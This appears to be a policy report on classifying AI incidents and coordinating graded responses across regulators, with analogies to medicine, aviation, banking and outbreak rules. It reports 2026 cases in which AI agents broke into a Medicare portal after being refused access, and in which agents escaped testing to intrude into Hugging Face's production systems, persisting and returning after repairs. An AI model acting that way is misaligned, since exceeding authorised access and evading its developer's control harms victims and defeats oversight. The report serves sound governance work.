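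### What should count, and how to measure it

Gomez and colleagues found three kinds of rule that miss incidents in the EU and California: rules that apply only once harm is confirmed, rules that assess each event alone, and rules whose terms nobody can test quickly. They also found a fourth problem in their ten cases, continuing harm with no clear beginning. Each problem reflects a choice that regulators have to make.

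Officials can verify confirmed harm, so a rule based on it produces few false alarms. But such a rule may come too late for stolen model weights or help with a weapon, whose effects the developer may never see. A rule based on danger catches these events earlier but requires harder judgements, such as whether the help was "expert-level". The World Health Organization's rules on outbreaks combine both approaches. Countries must always report four named diseases, including smallpox. For other outbreaks, they answer four questions and report if at least two answers are yes. AI regulators could do the same, with a list of dangerous events short enough to debate beforehand.

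The choice between counting single events and counting clusters matters most for harms such as Grok's images, where each image might seem limited but thousands an hour did not. Clusters are harder to identify. A single developer can link failures that share a technical component, but only someone who sees reports from several developers can notice the same behaviour in different models. In their summary *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado add that this requires shared definitions and agreements to exchange data. Regulators could begin by grouping incidents that share a developer and a technical cause.

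Time windows can also split a cluster of related incidents. In the Russian campaign, only intelligence analysts and journalists could see the connection between incidents, and each new incident had to fall within the window after the last one. If one came late, assessors would lose the link, and the framework has no way to restore it when new evidence appears.

Continuous harm needs a different measure. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 500,000 people, show risk factors such as signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Under the sixth criterion, this would justify escalation every week, and escalation would soon become meaningless. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a baseline and escalating when the rate rises abnormally, much as financial supervisors monitor fraud losses.

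A baseline can make an unacceptable level of harm look normal, especially if developers set it themselves. A rate also hides growth in the number of users. If ChatGPT's user base grew by 50% and the rate stayed the same, another 250,000 people would be at risk each week without triggering an alarm. Regulators should therefore watch both the rate and the number of people at risk, and assess the initial level of harm once as an incident in its own right.

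Numerical thresholds make it more likely that different regulators reach the same result, but they create arbitrary cutoffs. Under California's definition of catastrophic risk, 51 serious injuries in one incident meet the threshold but 50 do not. Descriptions such as "serious harm" avoid this, but officials have to interpret them under time pressure. The EU's category of breaches of fundamental-rights law is especially hard to apply quickly, because lawyers first have to list the relevant duties, decide what would breach each one and find a sign of the breach that a developer could detect. Gomez and colleagues recommend choosing such signs in advance.

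Classifying incidents by numbers also gives more weight to harms that are easy to count. The five-level severity scale worked poorly for distress, loss of dignity and emotional dependence. It also had no adjustment for children, although nearly 10% of the Grok content that one investigation recovered showed minors in sexual activities. Regulators could use numbers for deaths, injuries, money and countries affected, and descriptions with agreed examples for other harms. They could also adopt a simple rule that raises an incident's class by one when the victims are children.

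Near misses reveal failures before anyone gets hurt, and they are usually more common than accidents. Aviation authorities collect reports of them under rules that separate safety investigations from blame. AI near misses are harder to define. The OECD put them in its wider category of hazards because experts could not reliably distinguish them from other harmless events, and Sidhu and colleagues ask where a near miss ends and an incident begins. If the definition is too wide, regulators could receive reports of every blocked attempt and overlook the important ones. They can limit this by counting an event as a near miss only if a safeguard failed and severe harm could have resulted.

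### An illustration with four classes

The scheme below is an illustration built from these sources, and no government has adopted it. Officials start at class 4 and work down until the incident meets a class's condition. They treat incidents that share a root cause and occur within six months as one, as DORA does for financial firms.

| Class | Conditions (any one is enough) |
|---|---|
| 4. Catastrophic or irreversible harm | More than 50 people died or suffered serious injury; damage exceeded $1 billion; permanent damage in one country has serious effects in others |
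| 3. Serious or spreading harm, or loss of control | Somebody died or suffered serious injury; damage exceeded $10 million; harm occurred in two or more countries or is still spreading; the developer tried to correct or stop the system and failed, or cannot show that it could have; a model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; somebody took the weights of a dangerous model |
| 2. Limited unauthorised effect outside the developer | An AI system read, changed or disrupted something outside the developer without permission |
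| 1. Contained near miss | No effect outside the developer, but a safeguard failed in a way that could have led to class 3 or 4 |

The limits in class 4 come from California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the tests for harm abroad and dangerous capability come from Gomez and colleagues. The $10 million limit is a placeholder. Many everyday AI errors meet none of the conditions, so they receive no class.

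Irreversible harm should put an incident in the same class as a disaster only if it also has serious effects in other countries. Every death is irreversible, so without this requirement a single fatal accident would qualify.

### Where two regulators could disagree

The Medicare breach looks like class 2. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent first used the statistics site normally and broke in after the site denied it access to some information. Information Age later reported that OpenAI had told the Australian government that the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access.

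Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach relatively minor, but the prime minister called the breach "obviously unacceptable". *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Cambridge researcher Maurice Chiodo, who saw "a significant escalation in seriousness" compared with earlier incidents. These views can all be right, because the first concerns the damage and the others concern what the agent was willing to do and to whom. Putting the breach in Class 2 records its limited effect while still treating it as more than a technical fault.

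A regulator could still argue for class 3 because a developer that took 54 days to notice the breach had lost control of its agent. Another could answer that OpenAI could have stopped the agent at any moment if it had looked. Both readings cause problems. If not noticing counts as loss of control, almost every undetected intrusion is in class 3. If it doesn't, a developer with poor monitoring gets a lower class, because it can't fail to stop activity it hasn't noticed. Regulators could solve this by counting unauthorised activity as loss of control when it continues unnoticed for more than 24 hours. The Medicare intrusion apparently took place within about an hour, so it would stay in class 2.

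The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's technical account, that the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production machines, gained full administrative access to at least one and copied four private code repositories. A regulator that looked only at the effects might choose class 2, since nobody was hurt and Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion. A regulator that looked at control might choose class 3, because the agents were in contact again within days of OpenAI's repairs on 5 July. The first regulator could object that OpenAI's staff had been fixing an outage and had not realised that there were agents to stop. The 24-hour rule puts the incident in class 3, because the agents spent several days in Hugging Face's systems before OpenAI noticed.

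OpenAI counts the four other services that the agents used as part of the same incident. If any of the harm occurred in a second country, that would also put the incident in class 3. A regulator can apply that test only if it knows who the victims were and where, so the first report should include their locations even when their names stay confidential.

Regulators could also disagree about whether the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions form a cluster, because the time windows that Gomez and colleagues propose give different answers depending on which dates are used. The intrusions happened about three weeks apart, which is within all three windows. But Australia received its notice about seven weeks after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident. If regulators count from disclosure, the gap is too long for the 30-day window for a shared technical cause but within the 60-day window for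 a similar pattern of use. Both gaps meet the six-month rule in the four-class scheme, but regulators still have to decide whether the intrusions had the same root cause. If so, the Medicare breach moves into class 3 along with the Hugging Face intrusion, and a minor leak of statistics leads to a much stronger response.

Some disputes of this kind would remain even with longer definitions. The IAEA's manual for the nuclear scale includes worked examples of how to rate particular events, and AI regulators could write similar examples using the incidents of 2026. Each regulator would classify the incidents independently. The regulators would then compare their answers and publish the agreed class for each incident, with the reasons for it.

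## Agree which response follows each class of incident

Two regulators can put an incident in the same class and still respond differently, one with a letter and the other with a ban. The response table is meant to prevent this.

### Five response levels

The table below illustrates how five levels of response could match the four incident classes. No government has adopted it, and its time limits, which run from when a regulator receives a report, are starting points for negotiation. The levels are cumulative, so regulators that restrict a model also record the report and ask questions.

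| Response level | Trigger | Time limit | Duration | Appeal | Condition for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the report | Class 1 | Acknowledge within 3 working days | Regulators keep the record for 5 years | Developer may ask for corrections | None; regulators check monthly for related incidents |
| 2. Formal questions | Class 2, or a report too thin to classify | Send within 3 days; developer answers within 14 | 30 days at most | Developer may contest the scope, but must preserve its records meanwhile | Answers are complete and match the logs |
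| 3. Joint inspection or test | Class 3, or class 2 if the developer has not answered in time | Begin within 7 days | 60 days | To a court in the country of the regulator that ordered it | Inspectors know the cause, and the developer has agreed to repairs |
| 4. Restriction of a function or of internal testing | Class 3 if the cause is unknown or could recur; suspected class 4 | 72 hours | 14 days, renewable with new written reasons | Court decides within 7 days; restriction stays in force meanwhile | Somebody outside the developer has tested the repair |
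| 5. Suspension of the model | Class 4, if the model could do further harm that a restriction would not stop | 24 hours | 30 days, renewable with new written reasons | Court decides within 7 days; suspension stays in force meanwhile | Outside tests show that a restriction would now be enough; regulators then move to level 4 |

The Medicare breach was a class 2 incident, so Australian officials would have had three days from OpenAI's email to send formal questions. In practice, they needed five days to confirm the weakness and alert the cyber agency.

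The Hugging Face intrusion was class 3 under the 24-hour rule, so regulators would have begun a joint inspection within a week. They would also have restricted OpenAI's internal testing until somebody could explain how the agents got out. The restriction could have covered only hacking tests with reduced safeguards on machines that might reach the internet. The intrusion was over by the time OpenAI understood it, so the restriction would only have guarded against a repeat.

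Regulators could have restricted Grok's editing of photographs of real people and left the rest of the chatbot running. If many had done so at once, xAI would have had less to gain from disabling that function only where it was illegal.

Some incidents don't fit the scale. If a thief has copied a model's weights, suspending the developer's own version doesn't stop the thief from using the copy, so regulators would do more good by warning likely targets. A regulator that lacks the legal power to carry out a level's response would promise the nearest lawful step, such as making a public request to the developer or promptly sending evidence to a regulator that can act.

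### Why start low and escalate

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, set out the best-known argument for graded responses in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and finally the suspension and loss of a licence. A regulator normally starts at the base and moves up only if the firm fails to comply. Most cases should end near the base, where action takes few resources. In his overview *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite adds that firms cooperate more readily at the base when they can see that the regulator can escalate.

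Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, collect the main criticisms, and several of them matter for AI:

- Step-by-step escalation may be too slow for potentially catastrophic risks.
- Several regulators may send a firm confusing messages about who wants what.
- The top sanction may be so severe that nobody believes the regulator will use it.
- After a harsh measure, a regulator may struggle to return to a cooperative relationship.
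- A firm that causes widespread harm can get off lightly by cooperating, while a stubborn firm suffers for a minor breach.

The last objection, from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, is a good reason to set the initial response by incident class and adjust it according to the developer's conduct. Regulators can then respond to a class 4 incident with immediate suspension, however cooperative the developer is. A developer that ignores questions about a class 2 incident gets an inspection, but not a ban. The restriction level also reduces the problem of the unusable sanction, since regulators can credibly threaten something short of withdrawing a product that millions of people use.

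The evidence for the pyramid is mixed. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a literature review on a blog about regulatory practice, found 24 cases in which researchers had directly assessed the approach. The approach outperformed the alternatives in eight cases and did worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference, or the result depended on how officials applied it or on other reforms under way. Researchers had quantified only half of the successes. The blog's follow-up, *Responsive Regulation (5)* (2020), notes that critics can still point to a lack of clear evidence after almost 30 years of research.

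Studies of corporate crime are somewhat more encouraging. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies and found that mixtures of measures consistently deterred offending by individuals and companies, while punishment alone did not. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department summary of an earlier review by the same group, reports that punitive sanctions had no significant effect on offending by companies across ten studies. These findings support using inspections and questions as well as bans, though the mixture need not be arranged as a pyramid.

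Few of these findings concern several regulators acting on one firm, and those that do are discouraging. Regulatory Frontlines reports that differences between agencies, or between countries, can undermine a graded approach. Firms also tend to see regulators as harsher than the regulators intend, and some experience escalation as bullying. Publishing the response table would help with both problems, because a developer could see that an inspection was the normal next step and that other regulators would do the same.

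### Graduated sanctions among equals

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long managed shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems without a government or private owner in charge. One of her eight design principles was that people who break the rules face graduated sanctions, which start mild and grow with the number and seriousness of the offences.

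Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies of Ostrom's principles. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. This association doesn't show whether graduated sanctions make communities succeed or whether success allows communities to be lenient.

*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) compared graduated with strict sanctions in the laboratory. Graduated sanctions worked better in the long term, according to collective-action.info's *Preventing overexploitation of common-pool resources with sanctioning*.

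Historical records suggest otherwise. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) analysed the rules of 24 Dutch, English and Spanish commons that had each lasted at least 180 years. Commoners who could govern themselves used fewer sanctions of any kind and reserved graduated ones mainly for immediate threats to the shared resource. The paper suggests that sanctions may take more to design and enforce than researchers usually assume.

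The villagers and fishers Ostrom studied punished one another as equals, whereas a regulator has legal authority over a developer. Her work therefore applies better to how regulators should treat a counterpart that ignores the response table. In the repeated restriction game, one lapse ended cooperation for good, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. De Moor and colleagues credit Ostrom with challenging the belief that self-governing groups need it. Regulators could respond in steps that don't leave a dangerous model in use, first asking the counterpart for an explanation, then telling the other participants after a second lapse, and taking away its turn to lead investigations after a third.

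### How sure regulators must be

Regulators often have to act before they know whether an incident is grave. Suppose that wrongly suspending a model does 20 units of harm, because businesses and hospitals lose a tool they depend on, and that failing to suspend a dangerous one does 180. If p is the probability that the incident is grave, the expected harm is 20(1 − p) from suspending and 180p from doing nothing. Suspending does less expected harm when 180p > 20(1 − p), which means p > 20/200, or 10%.

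Suppose regulators can instead restrict one function, which would prevent the harm equally well and which they can undo within days. A wrong restriction causes a loss of only 5, so the threshold falls to 5/185, or about 2.7%. If the probability of a grave incident is 10%, the expected loss is 18 from either suspending or doing nothing, and 4.5 from restricting.

A restriction will usually prevent only part of the harm. When it prevents less, regulators must be surer that an incident is grave before they restrict, but can be less sure before they suspend instead. If a restriction prevents 80% of the harm, a grave incident still causes a loss of 36. Restricting is then better than doing nothing when 5(1 − p) + 36p < 180p, and suspending is better than restricting when 20(1 − p) < 5(1 − p) + 36p.

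| Share of the harm that a restriction prevents | Restrict if p is above | Suspend if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.7% | Never |
| 80% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 14% |
| No restriction available | – | 10% |

So a workable restriction lets regulators step in earlier and suspend less often. In the example, a restriction that prevents 80% of the harm almost triples the probability threshold for suspension.

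A low threshold also means many false alarms. Suppose regulators receive 100 unclear reports, 5 of which concern grave incidents, and restrict the model each time. 95 of the restrictions are unnecessary. If the other 5 work fully, the total loss is 475, compared with 900 if regulators did nothing. The policy is right on average, but officials would have to defend 19 mistaken restrictions for every justified one. If each mistake made the public or the courts less willing to accept the next restriction, the loss from a wrong restriction would be more than 5 and the threshold should be higher.

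Regulators will also value the losses differently. A country that hosts the developer might put the loss from a wrong suspension at 60, which raises its threshold to 60/240, or 25%. If both regulators think there is a 15% chance that the incident is grave, the host waits and the other suspends, although they agree on every fact. They are less likely to disagree about a restriction. Even if the host puts the loss from a wrong restriction at three times the other regulator's figure, its threshold is 15/195, or 7.7%, so both would restrict. This is another reason to make restriction the normal response when the facts are uncertain.

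Regulators can't tell a 2% probability from a 4% one in the first hours after an incident, so the table should state the thresholds in words. Being unable to rule out a grave incident might be enough for a restriction. A suspension should require positive evidence of one, such as confirmed injuries or a system that the developer has tried and failed to stop. A restriction lapses after 14 days because the inspection should have raised or lowered the estimated probability by then.

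### A common minimum or one identical response

An identical response is the easiest to predict, which matters because in the restriction game a regulator acts only if it can predict that its counterpart will too. But regulators that respond identically can do only what the least powerful of them can do, which today is little more than record reports and ask questions.

The alternative is a common minimum, in which each regulator takes at least the agreed step, or its nearest lawful equivalent, and may do more. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, recommends this approach for AI based on banking, where the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much capital banks must hold and national supervisors implement them. A minimum keeps strict regulators in the agreement because they don't have to weaken their own laws. However, it could become a ceiling if ministers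 treat it as all that anyone expects of them.

Some parts of the response still have to be identical, because a shared minimum doesn't stop regulators from giving contradictory orders. For example, one might order a developer to keep its logs while another orders it to delete them. The agreement should therefore include one rule on preserving evidence that every participant applies in the same way, except where national law forbids it.

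Regulators should also lift restrictions together. Once a restriction is in place, each regulator faces the restriction game again, but now chooses between keeping the restriction and lifting it. A regulator that keeps the restriction after its counterpart has lifted it bears the burden alone and gets 0. With those payoffs, a regulator that thinks its counterpart has more than a one-in-three chance of lifting early should lift too, even if both believe that the danger remains. One regulator's doubts about the other could therefore end a joint restriction within days. A shared test for lifting and a fixed period during which nobody lifts would remove most of that worry. If a court overturns the measure in one country, regulators elsewhere could review theirs within a week and publish the result, so that each knows what the others will do.

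### Automatic action or a duty to explain

Among the sources on enforcement, an American law on weak banks comes closest to an automatic response. According to Baldwin and Black, it specifies what the federal deposit insurer should do when a bank's capital reaches particular levels. Such a rule leaves officials little room to hesitate or yield to lobbying.

Automatic responses suit banks better than AI developers because a bank's capital is a number in its accounts, while officials have to judge the class of an AI incident from partial facts. If responses were automatic, a wrong classification would trigger the wrong action in every participating jurisdiction at once. A harsh automatic response may also tempt a developer to hide the incident.

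Under a duty to act or explain, a regulator either takes the agreed step within the time limit or tells its counterparts in writing why it won't, what it will do instead and when it will reconsider. Mehta calls Basel's version of this "guided discretion". One Basel rule requires banks to hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy. Supervisors must respond publicly to this measure of lending growth, but they make the final decision on how much extra capital to require. The aim is to make supervisors justify their decisions against a common reference point.

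The timing of the explanation matters as much as its content. Suppose that regulator A plans to restrict a model unless B has already opted out, and that B will restrict with probability p. If B always gives notice in time, A gets 4 when B joins and 2 when it doesn't, which averages 2 + 2p. If A always waits, it averages 2 + p. The plan is better whenever p is above zero, so A no longer needs to be two-thirds sure that B will restrict before acting. An explanation that arrives after the deadline doesn't help, because A may already have restricted the model alone. Regulators could therefore require one another to announce any opt-out in the first half of the time limit, which for a suspension means within 12 hours.

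This depends on B giving notice honestly. In the restriction game, B has little reason to do otherwise, since it does best by joining a restriction it expects A to impose. In the prisoner's dilemma version, B would rather stay silent, let A restrict and keep its own market open. In that case, the duty to explain needs to be enforced through the graduated steps described above, and silence should count as a more serious lapse than a poor explanation.

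Regulators could combine the two approaches. Recording a report and asking questions take little effort and do no lasting damage, so those steps can be automatic. At the three higher levels, regulators can have a duty to act or explain why they haven't. While the facts are unclear, a restriction could be the default, so that a regulator has to justify not imposing one.

### How medicine regulators do it

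Medicine regulators already link deadlines and actions to classes of danger across borders. The European Commission's *Management of rapid alerts arising from quality defects risk assessment* (2026) sets out how an authority that discovers a defective medicine warns its counterparts in Europe, in partner countries and at the World Health Organization. The Commission's companion document, *Management and classification of reports of suspected quality defects in medicinal products* (2026), defines the classes.

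| Alert class | Danger | Who receives the alert | How far a recall normally reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Potentially life-threatening | Every authority on the contact list | Patients, when needed |
| II | Could cause illness or the wrong treatment | Countries that received the product, or everyone if that is unclear | Pharmacies |
| III | Probably no significant hazard | Nobody, through this system | Wholesalers |

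The deadlines depend on how dangerous the defect is. An authority should classify a defect within one working day if it has complete information, and may give it a provisional class if it doesn't. It then has three working days to start dealing with a high-risk defect, or one if the defect could have a major effect on public health, and five days for a moderate risk. It must send a class I alert at the same time as it acts in its own country, and within 24 hours of notifying people there.

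Each alert recommends an action for all the affected authorities, but each authority runs its own recall. This is close to a common minimum with national discretion. Authorities outside Europe have joined without a new treaty. PIC/S (2017), a cooperation scheme among medicine inspectorates, aligned its alert procedure with the EU's and committed to updating it if the EU text changes. AI regulators could likewise align with whichever response table is established first.

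The medicine rules also have an equivalent of the reversible restriction. An authority that lacks the information for a final decision can quarantine a product, for example at wholesalers, to stop more defective packs reaching patients while it investigates. Before ordering a recall, it should consider whether patients would be worse off without the medicine and whether an alternative is available. AI regulators would have to ask the same about a hospital or power company that relies on a suspended model. The guidance also suggests reviewing a sample of high-risk cases within three to six months, to check whether the authority's action matched the danger given what it knew at the time.

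The comparison with medicine recalls has limits. A batch of tablets has a number and stays as the factory made it, but a developer can alter a model overnight, so regulators may suspend a version that nobody uses any more. Medicine authorities can also order a recall under their own law, and many AI regulators cannot.

### Untried proposals for AI

Researchers have proposed several ways of settling responses to AI risks in advance, but no regulator has tried them.

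Mengesha proposes a registry of if-then plans, called the Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios, and each plan would name the event that triggers action and the staff and money set aside for it. The registry's staff would then look for gaps and overlaps, such as six regulators planning to question a developer after a breakout and none planning to stop its tests. Developers with better plans might receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Regulators could see how their plans differ without having to agree, so the registry could be a first step towards a response table.

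Mehta proposes safety buffers, which would tighten controls on a developer's internal systems before an incident, much as riskier banks must hold more capital. One of three measures estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach, meaning how many systems and users it can affect. A model trained with 10^26 operations, with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, would score 4 × 10^25. Cutting its reach to 0.1 would lower the score to 8 × 10^24. The second measure is the number of hours experts have spent trying to break the model, weighted by the experts' independence and access. The third is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

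A poor result would bring stronger network isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or an outside audit. Recent trends would set the basic buffer, and a dangerous result in a capability test would tighten it at once. Since a sandboxed model has almost no reach, it would look nearly harmless, as OpenAI's agents might have before they broke out. Mehta anticipates this by setting a minimum value for the reach of highly capable models.

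A response table could be combined with buffers, so that a class 3 incident raises the developer's buffer for the following months. But Mehta concedes that a critic could call the measures "estimates layered on estimates" that give false assurance. He or she answers that pilot exercises should calibrate them first.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a regulator with graded responses into a computer simulation of the AI industry. The regulator monitors the rate of incidents and can respond with measures ranging from voluntary commitments and public advice to audits and sanctions. In one version, it must wait before using the same measure again, from 3 simulated months for a voluntary commitment to 10 for a sanction, unless a critical incident occurs. Regulators could adopt similar waiting periods to avoid imposing new measures on a developer before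 the last ones have had time to work.

The simulation provides no evidence that graded responses reduce incidents. Dave and colleagues built it to study how AI benchmark design affects the industry, and they describe it as a way to generate hypotheses. It has only one regulator, so it cannot show whether several regulators would keep to a common table of responses, and its audits cannot block a model's release.

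## Share reports, decide who leads and rehearse

The time limits in the response table start when a regulator receives a report, so they don't help a regulator that never receives one. A report that crosses a border can stall in an office, as the Medicare notice did, and secrecy laws, time zones and disagreements about who is in charge can also delay or block it.

### From the developer to the public

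A report goes through five steps. The deadlines below are illustrative and fit the time limits in the response table.

| Step | Main choice | Deadline | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to first regulator | Tell one regulator or all of them | 24 hours after staff first suspect an incident | Developer waits to finish its own investigation, or writes to the wrong office |
| First regulator to the others | Forward the full report or a short notice | 6 hours after receiving the report | Secrecy law forbids it, or nobody reads the message |
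| Joint classification | Lead decides or regulators vote | 24 hours after the notice | Regulators wait for better facts |
| Joint action | Act together or one after another | Time limit for the response level, with opt-outs in the first half | Everybody waits for the developer's home regulator |
| Public statement | One statement or several | Same day as the action, or sooner if people need to protect themselves | Contradictory accounts, or details that help attackers |

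Reporting to every regulator at once avoids most secrecy problems, but it requires one form that all of them accept and an up-to-date list of their addresses. The reporting deadline should run from the first suspicion of an incident, because if it ran from confirmation, a developer could postpone it by taking longer to confirm. The first report may leave several answers blank. Before filling it in, the developer should phone the victim, who may be able to cut off the intruder at once.

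The notice to other regulators can be shorter still. They need to know what the system did, where, whether it has stopped, and which products use the same model. Somebody should phone each office that hasn't acknowledged the notice within two hours. Cybercrime police already work this way because the Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime, requires each member country to have a contact available day and night.

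Regulators have to decide how many of them must agree on an incident's classification. Suppose five regulators judge an incident separately. Each has a 70% chance of recognising a class 3 incident and a 10% chance of wrongly putting a lesser one in class 3.

| Who can put the incident in class 3 | Serious incidents caught | Lesser incidents wrongly raised |
|---|---|---|
| The lead regulator alone | 70% | 10% |
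| Any one of the five | 99.8% | 41% |
| Any two | 97% | 8% |
| A majority of three | 84% | 0.9% |

Requiring two votes catches nearly every serious incident and raises fewer false alarms than relying on a single lead. These figures overstate the benefit of voting because they treat regulators' mistakes as independent, and five regulators who have read the same developer's report will often make the same mistake. If the vote is split, regulators can provisionally adopt the higher class, provided two of them support it, and lower it when new facts arrive.

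One office should write the public statement, which should give the agreed facts, the incident's class, the response, what is still unknown and the date of the next update. OpenAI kept adding to its account of the Hugging Face incident for two months, so a statement that presented the July facts as complete would have damaged the regulators' credibility.

### Who should lead

The lead regulator questions the developer, collects the evidence and proposes a response to the others. In the lead game, almost any rule for choosing the lead worked better than having no rule, as long as both players followed it. Existing systems use several rules.

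#### Place of establishment

Under the "one-stop shop" system in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the authority in the country where a company has its main establishment leads the investigation. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, where all the authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding vote.

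The rule is easy to apply and gives the company one authority to deal with, but it can be slow. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, opened an inquiry into WhatsApp's privacy notices in December 2018. Two years later it proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected, the Board told Ireland to reconsider, and Ireland imposed a €225 million fine in September 2021, 33 months after opening the inquiry.

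An authority that can't wait may take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. Norway used this power against Meta's targeted advertising in July 2023, and by the end of October the Board had extended the ban across the European Economic Area. A company with no European establishment has no lead authority. OpenAI was in this position in March 2023, when Italy's authority acted alone and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks.

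#### Place of harm

A regulator in the country where the harm occurred can examine the victim's computers and has a strong motive to act, but it often has no power over the developer. Services Australia could test its own server but could not make OpenAI hand over logs. An incident may also harm several countries, and the first victim to come forward may not have suffered the most.

#### Home and host supervisors

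Under the Basel Committee's principles, a bank's home supervisor oversees it as a whole, host supervisors oversee its business in their own countries, and the supervisors of each large bank meet in a "college". The collapse of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki in 2008 exposed the weakness of this arrangement. More than 300,000 people in Britain had deposited money in branches that Iceland supervised, and Iceland's deposit insurance fund could not repay them. Britain, which had relied on the home supervisor, froze the bank's assets under an anti-terrorism law.

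#### A rotating duty officer

Regulators could also take turns, with one office handling every new incident for a month. Everybody would then know who is in charge before an incident happens, and no country could complain that the rule favours another. But the office on duty may know nothing about the developer and have no legal power over it, so the role suits sending notices, chasing replies and counting votes, but not running an investigation that could last a year.

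### How the world grounded the 737 MAX

Aviation has a strong custom that when doubts arise about an aircraft, regulators look to the authority that certified its design to lead. For Boeing, that is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In March 2019, however, other regulators acted before the FAA did.

On 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another MAX had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. The times in the table are approximate.

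| Hours after the crash | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 | China tells its airlines to stop flying the MAX within nine hours |
| 40 | The FAA tells other authorities that the aircraft is airworthy |
| 48 | Singapore's suspension takes effect |
| 55 | Britain bans the aircraft from its airspace |
| 61 | The EU's suspension takes effect |
| 64 | The FAA says that it still has no basis for grounding the aircraft |
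| 83 | Canada grounds it, citing new satellite data |
| 85 | The United States grounds it |

China grounded the MAX because two new aircraft of that type had crashed soon after take-off. The FAA wanted data linking the crashes, and grounded the MAX when refined satellite tracks and evidence from the wreckage provided the link. The two authorities disagreed mainly about how much proof a grounding required, which nobody had settled beforehand. Britain and the EU banned the MAX within 13 hours of Singapore doing so, much as the restriction game would predict, since each new ban made the next one easier to defend.

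The FAA also had information that the others lacked. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a repair the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Foreign authorities that deferred to the FAA's judgement that winter could not see this estimate, which Congress published only in December 2019. After the second crash, Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France instead of the United States.

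The authorities didn't coordinate the aircraft's return to service either. The FAA cleared it in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021, while Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023.

AI regulators could avoid a similar scramble by combining the rules above. A rotating duty officer would be in charge for the first three days. The developer's home regulator would lead the investigation, because it usually has the strongest power to demand documents, but host regulators would keep the right to act on their own territory. If the home regulator had neither proposed a response nor explained its delay by halfway through the time limit, the lead would pass to the regulator that first confirmed harm in its own country. The rule relies on the time of confirmation because that is harder to dispute than the amount of harm.

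With this, the other authorities would have known in advance when they could stop waiting for the FAA, though it would not have made the agency act sooner. But aviation authorities had an easier task than AI regulators, because each could close its own airspace, while banning a model doesn't keep out an agent from a test abroad.

### The 24-hour rule for disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations are the closest existing model for sharing reports. A country has 48 hours to assess an urgent outbreak, and must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finding that it may be an international emergency. Every country has a contact office that WHO can reach at any hour. WHO may also ask a country about rumours, press articles and other unofficial reports, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours.

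Governments adopted these rules in 2005, after SARS. That outbreak began in southern China in November 2002, and WHO received an official report only in February 2003. The record since then is mixed:

- In April 2009, Mexico replied within about a day when WHO asked about an unusual respiratory outbreak. WHO declared an emergency over swine flu roughly two weeks later.
- Guinea notified WHO of Ebola in March 2014, about three months after the first known case. WHO then took more than four months to declare an emergency, by which time nearly 1,000 people had died.
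- At the end of 2019, WHO's office in China learned of a pneumonia cluster in Wuhan from the city health commission's website. WHO asked the national authorities about it on 1 January and got its answer on 3 January.

The 24-hour limit did little in the slowest of these cases, because it starts only after officials have assessed the outbreak. Doctors in Guinea didn't recognise Ebola for months, and OpenAI likewise took weeks to notice the Medicare breach. But the power to ask about unofficial reports helped in 2009 and 2020. A duty officer for AI incidents should have the same power, since victims and outside researchers revealed several of the 2026 incidents.

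Notifying WHO can also hurt the country that does it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021. Within two days Britain had suspended flights from the country, and many other governments did the same. South Africa's president protested that they were punishing his country for detecting the variant, and the next government to find one could reasonably hesitate to report it. A response table reduces this risk for AI, because it directs the response at a developer's model and not at the country that reported the incident. The country that hosts the developer would still bear some of the loss.

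### What governments have set up for AI

In the autumn of 2026, governments announced several arrangements that concern incidents in some way, but none has the parts that make the health rules work.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Contacts | Deadline | Not taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel, September | "Incidents", with no definition | Not public | None public | All other countries |
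| Call by leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission, September | "Serious safety incidents", with no definition | None | None | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India |
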